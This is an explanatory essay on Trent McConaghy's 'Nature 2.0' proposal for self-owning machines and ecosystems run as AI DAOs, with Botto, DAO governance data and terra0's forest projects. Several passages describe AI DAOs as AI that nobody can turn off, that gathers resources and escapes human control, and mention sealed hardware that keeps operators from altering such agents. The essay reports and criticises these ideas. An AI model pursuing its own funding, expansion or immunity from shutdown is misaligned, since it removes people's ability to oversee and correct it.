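# Trent McConaghy's "Nature 2.0": forests, land and machines that own themselves

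## AI programs that own and spend money

Nature 2.0 is a proposal for machines and ecosystems that own themselves. An AI program would run each one as an organisation that earns money, keeps it and spends it on its own upkeep. Trent McConaghy, an engineer and entrepreneur, described the idea in a June 2018 essay. According to a summary on the website of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), he had in mind self-driving cars, roads, wind farms and energy grids. He wanted their profits to fund a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every person.

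McConaghy worked on AI for nearly twenty years before he turned to blockchains, much of it on software for designing computer chips. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*, an interview by one of his early investors, covers the two firms where he was chief technology officer: Analog Design Automation, which Synopsys acquired, and Solido Design Automation, which Siemens acquired. Around 2013 he began to consider what else the technology behind Bitcoin could do. His next team built ascribe, a service for registering and selling digital art, but Bitcoin's limit of roughly ten transactions a second soon became a problem. The team then built BigchainDB, a faster database that shares control among a few dozen known computers instead of opening it to everyone. Ocean Protocol followed, a network for buying and selling data on which other people can train AI. Although McConaghy wants to give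 machines their own money, the Foresight Institute's *Trent McConaghy* profile gives his long-term goal as helping to ensure that humanity has a role in an increasingly autonomous world.

### How a program can hold money

A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers, so that no party can alter it alone. Its entries are tokens, units that stand for money, a share, a debt or a right. Normally a person controls tokens through a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, and whoever has the key can spend the tokens.

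Ethereum, the best-known blockchain after Bitcoin, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that run as written and can hold and pay out tokens. Each contract has its own address and balance, but no private key gives access to it. Tokens leave only when the conditions in the code are met. Gandorfer and Micheler (2025), in *Decentralized Organizations*, give the example of a contract that releases funds only after certain participants have voted. A contract runs on every computer in the network, so nobody can shut it down the way the owner of an online shop can switch off its servers, unless the programmers build in a way to do so, as they often do. McConaghy said in the interview that the Ocean team could still replace most of its own software if enough key holders agreed, and that they meant to give up this power gradually as the system settled.

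A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts. McConaghy defines a DAO as "autonomous code that can own stuff" and counts Bitcoin as one. But Hassan and De Filippi, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, report that the term now usually means an organisation built on top of an existing blockchain. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, describe the common arrangement, in which members hold governance tokens, propose changes and vote on them, normally with one vote per token. Nature 2.0 needs a DAO that holds funds without a group of human members.

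The DAO, a venture fund that opened on Ethereum in 2016, was the first famous example of a program that held money with nobody in charge. It quickly raised $160 million from strangers, with no managers or board. Someone then exploited a bug in its code to drain more than $50 million, and no central authority could get the money back, according to the University of Oxford (2018) law faculty's blog. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers agreed to switch to altered software that undid the theft, a change known as a hard fork. So code can hold money that no single person controls, but the people who run the network can still overrule the code if enough of them act together.

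### The AI DAO essays

In 2016 McConaghy began writing about what would happen if the code that owned things could also think. He defined an AI DAO loosely, as a DAO that uses AI or as AI that runs on decentralised computers. A companion essay defines it more narrowly, as an AI that owns itself and that nobody can turn off. It is a control loop that takes in information, updates its state and acts, and it has the money to keep doing so. In his account, DAOs give AI the resources it lacked, and AI lets DAOs make decisions by themselves.

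McConaghy thought an AI DAO differed from ordinary AI because it has access to resources, can gather more of them, and may be beyond human control once it is running. He compared it with AI agents in the video game Minecraft, whose gains stay inside the game, whereas an AI DAO gains money it can spend in the outside world. He predicted the first AI billionaire. The abstract of a later talk, *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, on PyVideo, refers instead to the first AI millionaires.

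The essays give three designs, which differ in where the intelligence sits.

- **AI at the edges.** The contract keeps simple, fixed rules, and AI programs take part from outside, for instance as its voters.
- **AI at the centre.** The contract's own decision rule is an AI.
- **A swarm.** Many simple agents interact, none of them clever, and complex behaviour comes out of the whole.

AI at the edges is the easiest to build, and McConaghy suggested starting with The DAO itself. A token holder delegates their vote to another smart contract. The simplest such contract votes yes on every proposal. A slightly better one votes at random, using recent blockchain data as the source of randomness. Next comes a linear classifier, which multiplies each fact about a proposal by a weight, adds up the results and votes yes if the sum passes a threshold. The most advanced version is a neural network with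 memory, which learns from the results of its earlier votes. *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, a blog post from the DAO software maker Aragon, highlights McConaghy's claim that because human token holders are busy, an AI that always votes keeps decisions from stalling for lack of a quorum.

Putting AI at the centre is much harder, because every computer in the network repeats a contract's calculations, which makes them expensive. McConaghy conceded in the interview that running an AI model of any real size directly on a blockchain was not very feasible. In practice the model has to run on a computer elsewhere and send its decisions to the contract, so it matters a great deal who runs that computer.

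McConaghy also described three routes to an AI DAO. A developer can add AI to an existing DAO, as with the automated voter. Someone can give a useful existing AI program a DAO to hold its earnings. Or a company can convert an online service that already runs with little human help, so that the service keeps the revenue. The Nature 2.0 essay later extended the third route to physical services such as cars and power grids.

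### ArtDAO, step by step

His worked example is an imaginary artist, ArtDAO.

1. An art engine generates a new image. It might use a deep neural network, or genetic programming, which breeds small programs by mutation and selection.
2. ArtDAO records its authorship with a time-stamped entry on the blockchain, through ascribe. It cannot hold the copyright, because it is not human.
3. It issues several editions of the image, as a printmaker does with an etching.
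4. It lists the editions on a marketplace, either a company's, such as Getty or Shopify, or a decentralised one such as OpenBazaar.
5. A buyer pays in ether, Ethereum's currency. The money goes to ArtDAO, and ascribe transfers the rights to display and resell the edition.
6. ArtDAO keeps the proceeds and starts again, a little richer.

McConaghy maintained in 2018 that this was "possible with today's technology". The payment loop certainly was, but several of the steps depended on outside suppliers. Generating images on Ethereum would cost too much, so McConaghy proposed renting computing from Amazon or from Golem, a decentralised alternative, and storing the files with similar outside services. ArtDAO would also rely on ascribe, his own company's product. It could pay all these suppliers, but it could not make them stay in business or keep it as a customer. It would also need somebody to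 write the code, launch it and notice when it broke, as well as buyers for the pictures.

A second version of the recipe is closer to The DAO. ArtDAO sells tokens to the public to raise its first funds. Outsiders then propose art engines, and people use a prediction market for each proposal to bet on how much ArtDAO would earn in two months if it chose that engine. ArtDAO adopts the engine with the highest forecast, a method of government by betting called futarchy. Other outsiders run the engine for a reward, and a scheme called TrueBit checks that they did the computation correctly. If the ether runs out, ArtDAO "dies" unless someone revives it. This version is easier to fund and replaces the programmer's judgement with market forecasts. But the token buyers get shares in ArtDAO, so it is no longer self-owning in the strict sense of having no owner and keeping its own income.

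### Botto, the nearest real case

Botto is an AI artist that has sold work since October 2021. The German artist Mario Klingemann conceived it and built it with a software collective, an art collection and a crypto studio. Right Click Save's *In Search of Aesthetic Consensus* reports that Botto released 52 works in its first year, one a week. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Botto's sales have reached the millions.

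Simon Hudson, who leads the DAO behind Botto, described its weekly cycle to Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO*. Botto generates about 70,000 images, and a "taste model" trained on earlier votes cuts them down to a small set (350, according to Botto's website). Token holders vote on these, and the winner is auctioned as an NFT, a token that marks ownership of a particular digital item. The proceeds are split between the voters and a treasury that pays for servers and further development. The votes also train the art engine for the following week.

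Up to the auction, Botto looks a lot like ArtDAO, but it differs in who decides and who gets paid. Botto's token holders choose the work for sale and vote on which AI models to add, which exhibitions to enter and how to spend the treasury. Under the rules on Botto's website, members get votes in proportion to the tokens they have locked up, and a proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast and a quorum of 500,000 tokens. Before the vote, human moderators review the proposal and members discuss it for a week. Members have recently been arguing over whether to set a minimum auction price while the art market is weak, a decision a self-owning artist would make itself.

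Hudson calls the DAO "a plutocratic system". One or two hundred people vote in a typical week. Klingemann keeps members from turning Botto into a tool they can prompt for pictures, so Botto's autonomy depends partly on a human. Hudson says the team has been automating the supporting systems and reducing its dependence on particular individuals.

The *Botto DAO governance and tokenomics relational sustainability brief* (INCA DAO Research, 2025) is harsher. It describes the weekly vote as unpaid work that trains the machine, while wealthy token holders make the economic decisions. It adds that the art engine runs outside the blockchain with help from a particular service provider, so whoever controls the servers can ultimately override a vote. The brief is short and polemical and shows little of its evidence, but its description of the engine fits what Botto's own team has said, since the treasury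 pays for servers that whoever runs them could turn off.

Botto is therefore an AI that earns money but does not own it. Part of its income goes to the voters, people decide how to spend the rest, and its engine runs on machines it does not control. The DAO seems to agree that Botto is not yet fully autonomous, since Botto's website lists "a fully autonomous and immortal artist" among its hopes for the future.

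### How DAOs work in practice

Botto is fairly typical of DAOs in this. The legal scholars Gandorfer and Micheler concluded that the words "decentralised" and "autonomous" in "decentralised autonomous organisation" are mainly aspirations. They also found that DAOs vary too much for a general verdict. Some have a hierarchy much like a company's, and the use of smart contracts does not determine whether a DAO is autonomous or decentralised.

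Balietti and colleagues gathered figures on voting in DAOs. In a sample of 342 DAOs, voters who each held more than 5% of the vote on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was around 6.3%, compared with 70 to 80% in traditional corporations. In another sample, of 872 DAOs, insiders such as developers and administrators had enough votes on average to decide alone in 7.54% of them. Votes can also be bought, since governance tokens trade on the open market. In 2024, without exploiting a bug, a trader known as Humpy gathered enough tokens in the lending service Compound to pass a proposal that sent part of its reserves to a vault under Humpy's control.

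Weiss quotes Ali Yahya of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in June 2026 that the industry had spent ten years rediscovering "that direct democracy is a bad idea". But Yahya still expects new founders to reinvent the DAO.

This counts against McConaghy less than it might seem, because an AI DAO with no token holders has nobody to skip the vote and no votes to buy. But the problem with Botto's servers still applies. Some person or company runs the hardware, some programmer can usually change the code, and removing the human voters gives those people more power.

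Low turnout makes McConaghy's automated voter more attractive and more powerful. When only 6% of members vote, an agent that always votes has far more influence than it would if everyone did. Balietti and colleagues cite an early attempt, Ailve DAO, in which an AI agent analyses proposals, votes on them and can pay out funds automatically. They worry that if such agents displace most human activity in a DAO, its members will have little control over what the agents do in their name.

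## The argument of the Nature 2.0 essay

In the 2018 essay "Nature 2.0: The Cradle of Civilization Gets an Upgrade", McConaghy moved the idea of the AI DAO from the art market to cars, roads and forests. He thought that a machine that owned itself and covered its own costs would have a lot in common with a wild ecosystem, and that people could make ecosystems self-owning and self-supporting too by giving them money and a program to spend it. *Autonomous Building Cyber-Physical Systems Using Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024) counts McConaghy among the earliest people to propose self-owning physical things, along with the art group terra0, which described a self-governing forest in 2016.

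### Machines from one side, ecosystems from the other

McConaghy begins with blockchains. According to BIEN's summary of the essay, he sees Bitcoin as a public utility that no company or government runs and that pays people in tokens to work for it. He then turns to AI DAOs, which he thinks can obtain rights under existing law. His argument depends on those rights because a car that owns itself has to be able to buy insurance and sign for repairs.

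Fairhead (2018) recorded the next part of the argument in *Web3 notes*, at a session on Nature 2.0 that October. McConaghy calls today's ecosystems Nature 1.0. A tree needs nutrients and rain, reproduces by itself and lives in symbiosis with other species. It is part of a forest, and the forest is part of the planet; in the notes, these are "higher levels of integration". None of this requires money, a legal identity or an owner, although most forests do legally have an owner.

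"Nature 2.0" describes machines moving toward self-ownership in stages. A self-driving car is smart, and a self-owning car also has rights. Trucks, roads, wind farms and power grids could follow, each charging its users and paying for its own upkeep.

For ecosystems, McConaghy works in the opposite direction. In the long extracts in P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0*, he starts with rights, which several rivers and lakes had already gained. He then adds AI to make decisions and a blockchain wallet to pay for things. Together these could remove ecosystems' "dependence on human stewards". He seems to have revised the essay after June 2018, since he mentions a bill of rights for Lake Erie that voters approved only in February 2019.

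The two routes differ more than they seem to, because a taxi already has a job. Its program only has to do that job and maintain the car. A river has no job to write into a program, so somebody has to decide whether its AI should look after the fish, the flow of water or the towns on the banks. Breitling's *Web3 and Ecosystemic Resilience* mentions one imagined answer, Karl Schroeder's "deodands", which are AI systems that identify with an ecosystem and defend its interests. They sell limited access to its resources, hire guards and pay scientists to monitor it. A programmer still has to choose what counts as the ecosystem's interest.

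Fairhead's notes also sketch how to make a farm own itself. Somebody sells tokens to the public, buys a farm with the money, fits it with sensors and sets up a DAO. The sensor readings go into an AI model, which hires, fires, invests and buys supplies. The notes draw on a second presentation as well, so this plan may not be McConaghy's. It has the same problem as the version of ArtDAO that sold tokens, because the people who paid for the farm will presumably want something in return.

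Both routes lead to what McConaghy calls "a future of abundance". *Sovereign Nature*, by A Certain Everything, describes this as a move from games where one side's gain is the other's loss to games where everybody wins. A Certain Everything did the branding for the Sovereign Nature Initiative, which launched in Berlin in June 2019 to fund research, prototypes and art related to Nature 2.0. Self-owning machines could well make some things cheaper, since a driverless taxi has no driver to pay. But they would not create more land, and land used for a road cannot also be forest.

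### DAOs as a form of life

McConaghy told The Jim Rutt Show in 2019 that DAOs are "a new form of life", an idea he credited to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. His example was Bitcoin, which is hard to kill because thousands of copies of its ledger exist around the world and it pays people to keep it running. At the time, the network awarded 12.5 bitcoins about every ten minutes to one of the "miners" whose computers secure it, and a miner's chance of winning was proportional to the computing power it contributed. McConaghy called Bitcoin resilient and "anti-fragile", meaning that attacks leave it stronger. After each attempted hack, he said, people fixed the bugs, and he knew of no major one since 2013.

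The comparison works up to a point. Natural selection needs things that vary, pass on their features and leave different numbers of copies. Blockchain software is usually open for anyone to copy and change, and McConaghy noted that Litecoin and Zcash began as modified versions of Bitcoin. Several disputes over Bitcoin's direction ended with each camp running its own version, and he thought three or four of these versions were worth about a billion dollars each. An AI DAO could also adapt during its lifetime, as ArtDAO would if it bred its image-making programs and kept the ones whose pictures sold.

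But this evolution depends mostly on people, who find the bugs, write the new versions and choose which one to run. A forest can grow back after a fire without a maintenance team, while Bitcoin would stop if its miners switched off their machines. Bitcoin is also a favorable example because it survived. The DAO had a bug too, and it did not survive the theft that followed. *Bitcoin, a DAO?* (2026) treats even Bitcoin's status as a DAO as open to debate.

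The idea of ever higher levels of integration is weaker still. The cells of a body have a common interest because they mostly live or die together, but trees in a forest compete for light, and many other species there are parasites. Joining self-owning things into a larger system therefore gives them no particular reason to cooperate. They also might not stay separate. Balietti and Saggese (2025) suggest that centralisation is so common in human systems because it has an evolutionary advantage in coordination, efficiency and scale. If they are right, a market of a million independent cars could end up as one very large fleet.

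### When the roads want to eat the forests

Fairhead's notes include a central question about the proposal, "what happens when the roads want to eat the forests?" Selection among self-funding entities favours those that gather resources and use them to grow, whether or not they benefit a forest or its neighbours.

In an invented example, a hectare of forest earns 200 euros a year from timber and visitors, but would earn 2,000 euros as part of a toll road. The road's program offers the forest's program 1,000 euros a year for the hectare. If the forest's program maximises income, it accepts, and both DAOs are richer. If it has a rule against selling, the hectare stays forest. The road then expands wherever land lacks such a rule, and its growing income pays for more land and better lawyers, all without any program malfunctioning or anyone breaking the law.

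Bitcoin, the best-known "organism" of this kind, is a real but milder example. McConaghy described it as an optimiser whose goal is to maximise its own security, measured by the computing power of its miners. It pays for more computing power, which uses more electricity, whether or not its users need it. Rutt put the cost of running the network at around 5% of Bitcoin's market value each year, compared with less than 1% for the US banking system. McConaghy agreed that Bitcoin was grossly inefficient and said that its size made people reluctant to change it, though he expected newer networks to avoid the waste.

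McConaghy has a reasonable reply. He calls blockchains "incentive machines", and whoever designs one can choose what it pays for. Ocean's design, for example, rewards people for supplying useful data. A network could pay forests for keeping their trees, and then the forests that kept the most trees would have the most money. This could work, but the good result would come from the people who chose the target and funded the payments. Evolution would select for whatever target they chose, even if it was a mistake.

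Merkle, for his part, did not leave the goal to evolution. Although he expects DAOs to undergo Darwinian evolution, a topic of Epicenter's *Merkle* interview, the DAO he proposed for governing a country has human welfare written into it. Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, asks every citizen to rate the past year from 0 to 1. The average is that year's annual collective welfare, or ACW. A second figure, democratic collective welfare or DCW, takes in later years as well:

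DCW this year = 0.05 × ACW this year + 0.95 × DCW next year

This year's ratings therefore count for 5% of the total, next year's for 4.75%, and each later year's for slightly less. Laws then pass or fail by futarchy, in which traders bet on how each law would affect DCW. One can object to the measure, for example because it gives forests no vote, but the system has a stated purpose other than its own growth. McConaghy's self-owning road has no such purpose unless somebody adds one.

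McConaghy does not think evolution should simply take its course. In the essay he calls AI DAOs a double-edged sword and warns that people might "inadvertently give all our control to the bots". In *bci/acc*, a later talk about advanced AI, he considers the position "Let go, this is evolution" and rejects it because humanity wants a role in the future. This sensible reason applies equally to a planet of self-owning roads.

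### A basic income from car profits

McConaghy's main promise to people is a universal basic income, which he wanted to answer worries about AI taking jobs. He credits JP Doomernik with the plan for funding it. A self-owning car would work as a taxi, pay for its fuel and maintenance, and send its profit to a "UBI chain", a blockchain that divides the money equally among everyone who can show they are human. Self-owning trucks, roads and power grids would also send their profits to the chain.

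Suppose, using invented figures, that each car makes a profit of 500 euros a month and the basic income is 1,000 euros a month. A city of a million people would then need two million cars, or two per person. Even the United States has fewer than one car per person, and a shared taxi should replace several private cars. With one taxi for every ten residents, the same profit per taxi would give each resident 50 euros a month. Each taxi would have to make 10,000 euros a month to cover the basic income.

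The passengers would have to supply that profit. If the ten residents who share a taxi are also its only customers, they pay 10,000 euros a month above the cost of running it and then get 10,000 euros back. Like a tax on taxi rides, the scheme moves money from people who travel a lot to people who seldom travel, without making the group richer. Trucks, roads and grids would add money, but much of it would also come from the public through prices and tolls.

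A driverless taxi saves the driver's wages. While human drivers still set the going fare, it can charge almost as much as they do and keep the difference. Once most taxis are driverless, they compete with each other and fares fall towards cost. Ownerless cars might push fares lower than ordinary companies would, because a car with no investors can keep running as long as it covers its bills, while investors leave a business that earns them nothing. Passengers would then get the saving as cheap travel, which is abundance of a kind but leaves very little for the UBI chain.

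McConaghy also leaves out some costs when he counts "just gas and maintenance", including insurance, computing and the car itself. A car that costs 30,000 euros and lasts five years has to set aside 500 euros a month to replace itself. That would use up the whole profit in the example above if it had not already been counted.

The road-and-forest problem also applies here. A car can buy a second car only if it keeps some of its profit, so over time the cars that pay no basic income would outnumber the ones that do, unless every car had to pay. Somebody would have to enforce that rule, and a government able to enforce it could fund a basic income by taxing ordinary taxi companies, without any self-owning cars.

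Roads and power grids are more likely to earn steady profits because they face less competition. But less competition can also lead to overcharging, which is why governments often limit tolls and electricity prices. If a basic income depended on those profits, the public would have an awkward interest in high prices.

McConaghy thinks paying the money out is the easy part, and says that even an imperfect proof of being human would do. But an imperfect proof would attract a lot of fraud if the payment were 1,000 euros a month, because each invented person would collect a full share. In an online discussion of Shea (2018), in *A Response to Nature 2.0*, Fairhead raised a different worry about how people would find purpose once AI had taken their jobs and a basic income had removed the need to work. Any generous basic income raises this problem, however a country pays for it.

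### Sovereign agents

McConaghy kept the idea but changed its name in *Towards Sovereign General Intelligences*, an undated talk. The talk starts with a bot that predicts prices or trades on them. At first a person owns the bot and takes the earnings. Then the bot becomes a smart contract. Finally it has no owner and keeps the money, which makes it a "sovereign agent". Swarms of these agents come next, followed by sovereign cars, trucks, roads, wind farms and grids, and then sovereign rivers, lakes and forests.

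The machines and ecosystems are much the same as in 2018, but the starting point is more practical, because a trading bot needs no garage, land or driving licence. It is harder to see how a trading bot leads to a sovereign forest. Making money from price movements doesn't teach a bot to look after trees, and the slides move from power grids to rivers without explaining the step. The slides also leave out the basic income, although McConaghy discusses it, along with Nature 2.0, in connection with job losses in Existential Hope Podcast's *From Starships to Tokens*.

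In another talk, *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies* (late 2023), McConaghy says that decentralised data feeds, prediction feeds and AI agents are already sovereign. He defines any smart contract as sovereign if it has no governance, meaning that nobody has the power to change it. This is a very low standard, because such a contract might hold no money and make no decisions. An AI agent might also run through such a contract while its owner collects everything it earns.

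### How the 2018 forecast turned out

McConaghy wrote, "We're much closer to this than you may think." He named Ocean, PolkaDot, SingularityNET and Fetch.ai as projects already building the foundations for self-owning agents, and expected the change to look slow at first and then very fast. He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

Ocean, McConaghy's own project, did produce working software. In July 2025 Ocean Protocol was inviting people to enter their AI models in Predictoor, a service that pays tokens for correctly predicting whether a price will rise or fall. Ocean Protocol's *Summer’s a great time to learn AI*, from the same summer, also advertises Ocean Nodes, software for running AI on private data without exposing it. These are real building blocks, but the advertising is aimed at people who want to earn money from bots they own, so Predictoor is still at the first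 stage of McConaghy's sequence.

Other groups have come closer to parts of the idea. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) names the Endowment of Climate Intelligence as the first legally registered AI DAO, and describes a cycle in which a model's earnings pay for better versions of it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on AI agents that keep running after their owners die, cites a 2025 case study by Hu and Rong of spore.fun, an evolution experiment with "sovereign AI agents". Those agents run inside sealed areas of processors, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering the program. This addresses part of Botto's server problem, but the operator can still shut the machine down.

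Physical things have moved more slowly. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) cites a prototype for self-owning buildings and robot swarms that coordinate through a blockchain. Eight years after the essay, that prototype is much less than the self-owning taxis, roads and power grids that McConaghy expected to pay everyone an income.

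## terra0's design for a forest that buys itself

Two years before McConaghy's essay, a group of Berlin artists designed a forest that would sell its own timber until it could buy itself. Both the group and the design are called terra0, and the project is separate from Nature 2.0. Paul Kolling told Garutti, in *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?*, that it began as a one-semester assignment on nature when he and Paul Seidler were students at the Berlin University of the Arts. They published a white paper, *terra0*, with Max Hampshire in May 2016. *terra0* draws on three sources for the idea of a program that earns enough to cover its own costs: a 2011 discussion in a Bitcoin forum, the Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn's self-owning taxis, and early essays by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum.

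The two projects also work in opposite orders. McConaghy's rivers and forests get rights first, then a program and a wallet. Kolling and Seidler noticed that European law closely ties being able to own things to being a person, and they wondered whether people would have to treat a forest as a person if it could own something. A smart contract looked like a way to try this, since it can hold money without anyone's permission. But being able to hold money doesn't by itself let a contract hold a title deed, and terra0 has run into this problem repeatedly.

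### From token sale to self-ownership

The white paper's design works as follows.

1. A smart contract sells terra0 tokens to the public for a fixed period. Each token is a debenture, a certificate of debt that the holder can later sell back.
2. The project's founders receive the money and buy a forest.
3. They sign the land over to a "non-human actor", which is the forest as represented by a second smart contract. The forest now owns itself but owes its purchase price to the token holders.
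4. A program analyses satellite pictures of the land and estimates the number, age and condition of the trees.
5. Every six months an oracle, a service that feeds outside facts to a blockchain, passes these figures to the contract.
6. The contract works out how much wood it can sell while the tree population stays constant or grows at a set rate. It then sells that amount as "Woodtokens", which are licences to log.
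7. The buyers fell the trees and take them away themselves, a common arrangement in German forestry, so the forest needs no loggers of its own.
8. The contract uses its income to buy back the terra0 tokens. Once it has them all, the forest owes nothing and can save up for more land.

The buy-back improves on the version of ArtDAO that sold shares to the public by giving investors a way out. But the code cannot make the founders buy the land in step 2 or sign it over in step 3, so investors have to trust them. Token holders also seem free to refuse to sell. Someone who held out for a better price, or who lost the private key to their tokens, could keep the forest from ever fully owning itself.

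The contract also relies on the accuracy of the data it receives. The image analysis runs on an ordinary server, which posts its results on a public web page for the oracle to copy. If whoever runs the server doubles the reported number of trees, the oracle will copy the wrong number and the contract will sell too much wood. Using several independent data suppliers would make such tampering harder, but each would have to be paid. A satellite picture also misses much of what a forester would look for, such as beetles under the bark or a buyer who has felled the wrong tree.

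### From fixed rules to an AI that copies itself

Seidler and colleagues assembled seven criteria for an autonomous agent: it covers its own costs, responds to feedback, copies itself, deals with people as a peer, behaves like a simple organism, adapts to its surroundings and evolves. They then described three versions of the forest, which meet three, five and all seven criteria respectively.

The simplest version follows fixed rules. It can buy more land, but the founders then have to adjust its program by hand.

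In the middle version, the contract does all the calculations itself and uses outside databases to set its prices. It learns which trees are the most profitable and sells or grows only those. The artists could not build this in 2016 because they saw no way to run the image analysis inside a smart contract.

The most advanced version is a full AI. When it has enough money, it sets up independent copies of itself with settings suited to different climates and vegetation. Each new version is supposed to compete better than the last.

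An ecologist would probably prefer the first version because its rules, though crude, limit the harvest. A program that grows only the most profitable trees could turn a mixed forest into a plantation, and competition between its copies would favour whichever made the most money from wood. Such a forest would expand for much the same reasons as a self-owning road, and might harm wildlife nearly as much.

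### How long the debt would last

The white paper calculates how long a hectare of spruce would take to pay for its own land. The land costs 10,000 euros and grows up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year, which sell for 30 euros each. At 300 euros a year, that takes about 33 years. The artists point out that the calculation ignores the rising value of the trees as they age. It also leaves out interest and running costs, although the design needs satellite pictures, a server and an oracle. Kolling told Garutti about another cost: German forest owners have to keep their forests open to the public and maintain the paths.

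Interest matters because Seidler told Garutti that the investors would get their money back "with a small profit". An invented example with a larger forest shows how much difference a small profit makes. The land costs 100,000 euros. Each year the forest sells 70 cubic metres of wood at 50 euros, which brings in 3,500 euros, and spends 1,000 euros on running costs. That leaves 2,500 euros for the debt:

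debt next year = debt this year × (1 + interest rate) − 2,500

Without interest, the forest clears its debt in 40 years. At 2%, 2,000 of the 2,500 euros it earns in the first year go to interest, so the debt falls by 500 euros, and clearing it takes about 81 years. At 3%, the first year's interest is 3,000 euros, so the debt grows to 100,500 euros and keeps growing, and the forest never owns itself. The forest can clear its debt only if the rate is below 2.5%, the point at which interest equals its earnings.

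To clear the debt in 40 years at 3%, the forest would have to cut and sell about 107 cubic metres of wood a year, about 50% more than before. If only 70 cubic metres grow back each year, the rest would come from the standing forest, leaving less wood to sell later. A strict limit in the contract would prevent this, but the investors would lose money. They would have a good reason to press the founders for a looser limit, and in the simplest version, the founders can still change parts of the system.

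Older trees may well be worth more, as the white paper notes, but the forest can't raise money from them without felling them or borrowing against them. It would be better off with donors, or with investors who charged no interest.

Paying off the debt would not end the pressure to log either if the forest is supposed to expand. With the same invented figures, saving for a second plot of the same size would take another 40 years, and extra logging would shorten that time.

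### A test in Brandenburg

terra0 tried the design on a real piece of woodland about 30 kilometres east of Berlin. According to the group's own account on the website Weird Economies, the plot covered 0.1 hectares and held roughly 100 conifers, mostly spruces. terra0 used the land for free and did not own it.

The group tried counting the trees by hand and with drones, then chose satellite pictures because they needed the least regular work. But even one set of pictures a year cost more than the wood could bring in. According to the white paper, a plot that size grows about one cubic metre of wood a year, worth 30 euros. The group also could not find buyers for such small amounts.

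A larger forest would spread the cost of the pictures over more trees and could offer buyers a worthwhile load, so the design might still work. But the test shows that a self-owning forest has to start big, with a large debt. The group also cited the unclear legal status of smart contracts, and turned to smaller experiments.

### Plants with wallets

For *Flowertokens* (2018), terra0 grew 100 dahlias in a Berlin co-working space and sold a digital token for each one. A camera photographed the plants, and a program updated each token as its flower grew. The work tested whether a digital record could track a living thing, and how people would trade something that kept changing. In Outland's *Simon Denny & terra0*, Kolling recalled that collectors rediscovered the tokens in 2021 and traded them at high prices as early examples of NFTs. Those prices reflected the tokens' place in the history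 of digital art and had little to do with the dahlias' growth.

*Premna Daemon*, from the same year, was a bonsai tree with a wallet. LAS Art Foundation's *terra0 Forest* (2023) explains that a small computer monitored the soil's moisture and temperature and displayed the tree's condition. Visitors could donate ether. When the tree needed water, light or pruning, its contract sent some of the money to the art institution hosting it, whose staff did the work. Kolling said the piece tested whether people would give money to a living thing without getting anything in return.

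The bonsai had money but no land, and it stood in other people's buildings. The artists wrote its rules, and the staff carried them out. In its account on Weird Economies, terra0 concluded that technology like this lets nonhuman actors take part in contractual relations. That seems to overstate the bonsai's role, because it was the artists and their hosts who agreed to the arrangement. The bonsai was closer to an automatic device with an account than to a party to a contract. Still, the payments worked on a real blockchain, and three more European institutions hosted the tree after its first exhibition.

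With *Seed Capital*, shown at the Art Dubai fair in 2022, people could buy a digital "certificate of care" for any fifteen-minute slot, but only while sensors showed that the plant was healthy. Kolling told Outland that somebody who already had a certificate might want the plant to do badly, so that nobody could make more of them. To address this, terra0 left the plant's care to the group running the booth, which received a share of the sales.

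### The Pittsburgh tree

terra0 next wanted to give a single tree its own land. The first plan was for New York in 2021. A company run through a blockchain would lease the ground under a tree, and the artists would then hand their shares back to the company, leaving no human owners. The plan apparently never went ahead, since Kolling later called a tree in Pittsburgh the group's first work on American land.

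That tree is a black gum, planted in May 2022 for the Carnegie International exhibition as *A tree; a corporation; a person*. The Carnegie Museum of Art says a local community college donated the land. The legal body behind the work is the Pittsburgh Lobby for Tree Personhood, a non-profit of a kind that American law allows to campaign. The museum calls the tree the lobby's "de facto owner". Each year, a smart contract issues digital certificates in thanks for the museum's watering, pruning and pest control.

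The qualifier "de facto" matters here because the tree is not yet a legal person. As Kolling described the arrangement to Outland in 2023, the land belongs to the lobby, which is supposed to persuade a court that the tree is a person. If it succeeds, the lobby will become a company with the tree as its sole owner and only board member. Until then, the tree depends on a human organisation for its land and on the museum for its care. The contract determines when certificates are issued, but people still have to argue the tree's case in court and prune its branches. Kolling said that the plan takes personhood and property to an "absurd conclusion", so it may work better as a demonstration of the problem than as a solution.

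### Putting people back in

The artists had meanwhile changed their minds about AI. Seidler told Garutti that the three levels in the white paper came from an overly gentle view of AI and were based more on science fiction than on what the technology could do. Seidler now wanted to look at how automation hides and exploits human labour, and preferred rules that people could contribute to over an AI that gave them orders. Kolling wanted something that could last much longer than a human life, and thought communities were better at lasting than any technology because they pass on what they know.

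They also came to see the logging differently. Early audiences had objected that making a forest cut down its own trees was cruel, a form of self-harm. Kolling first answered that people exploit every forest in some way, and that even a nature reserve exists because somebody has worked out what it is worth. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks German forests are untouched, but it gives no reason to prefer a forest that exploits itself. By 2023 Kolling was calling the original model "exploitative", much like ordinary forestry. By then the group had rewritten the white paper so that money would come from people who wanted to look after the forest.

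terra0 had already begun to raise money from art about forests instead of from their wood. The Elysian describes *Two Degrees* (2021), a set of digital artworks based on laser scans of a German forest, which the group sold at Sotheby's. They will delete themselves if the world warms by two degrees. The idea was to give collectors a financial stake in the climate, although no single collector can do much about the temperature.

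### Autonomous Forest

The new model became *Autonomous Forest*, which opened in November 2025 on two plots of mainly birch and alder in Reesdorf, south-west of Berlin. LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest* (2025) describes an arrangement between a German non-profit association and a DAO called the Community Council. Peaster's *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (2025) confirms that the association holds the legal title to the land.

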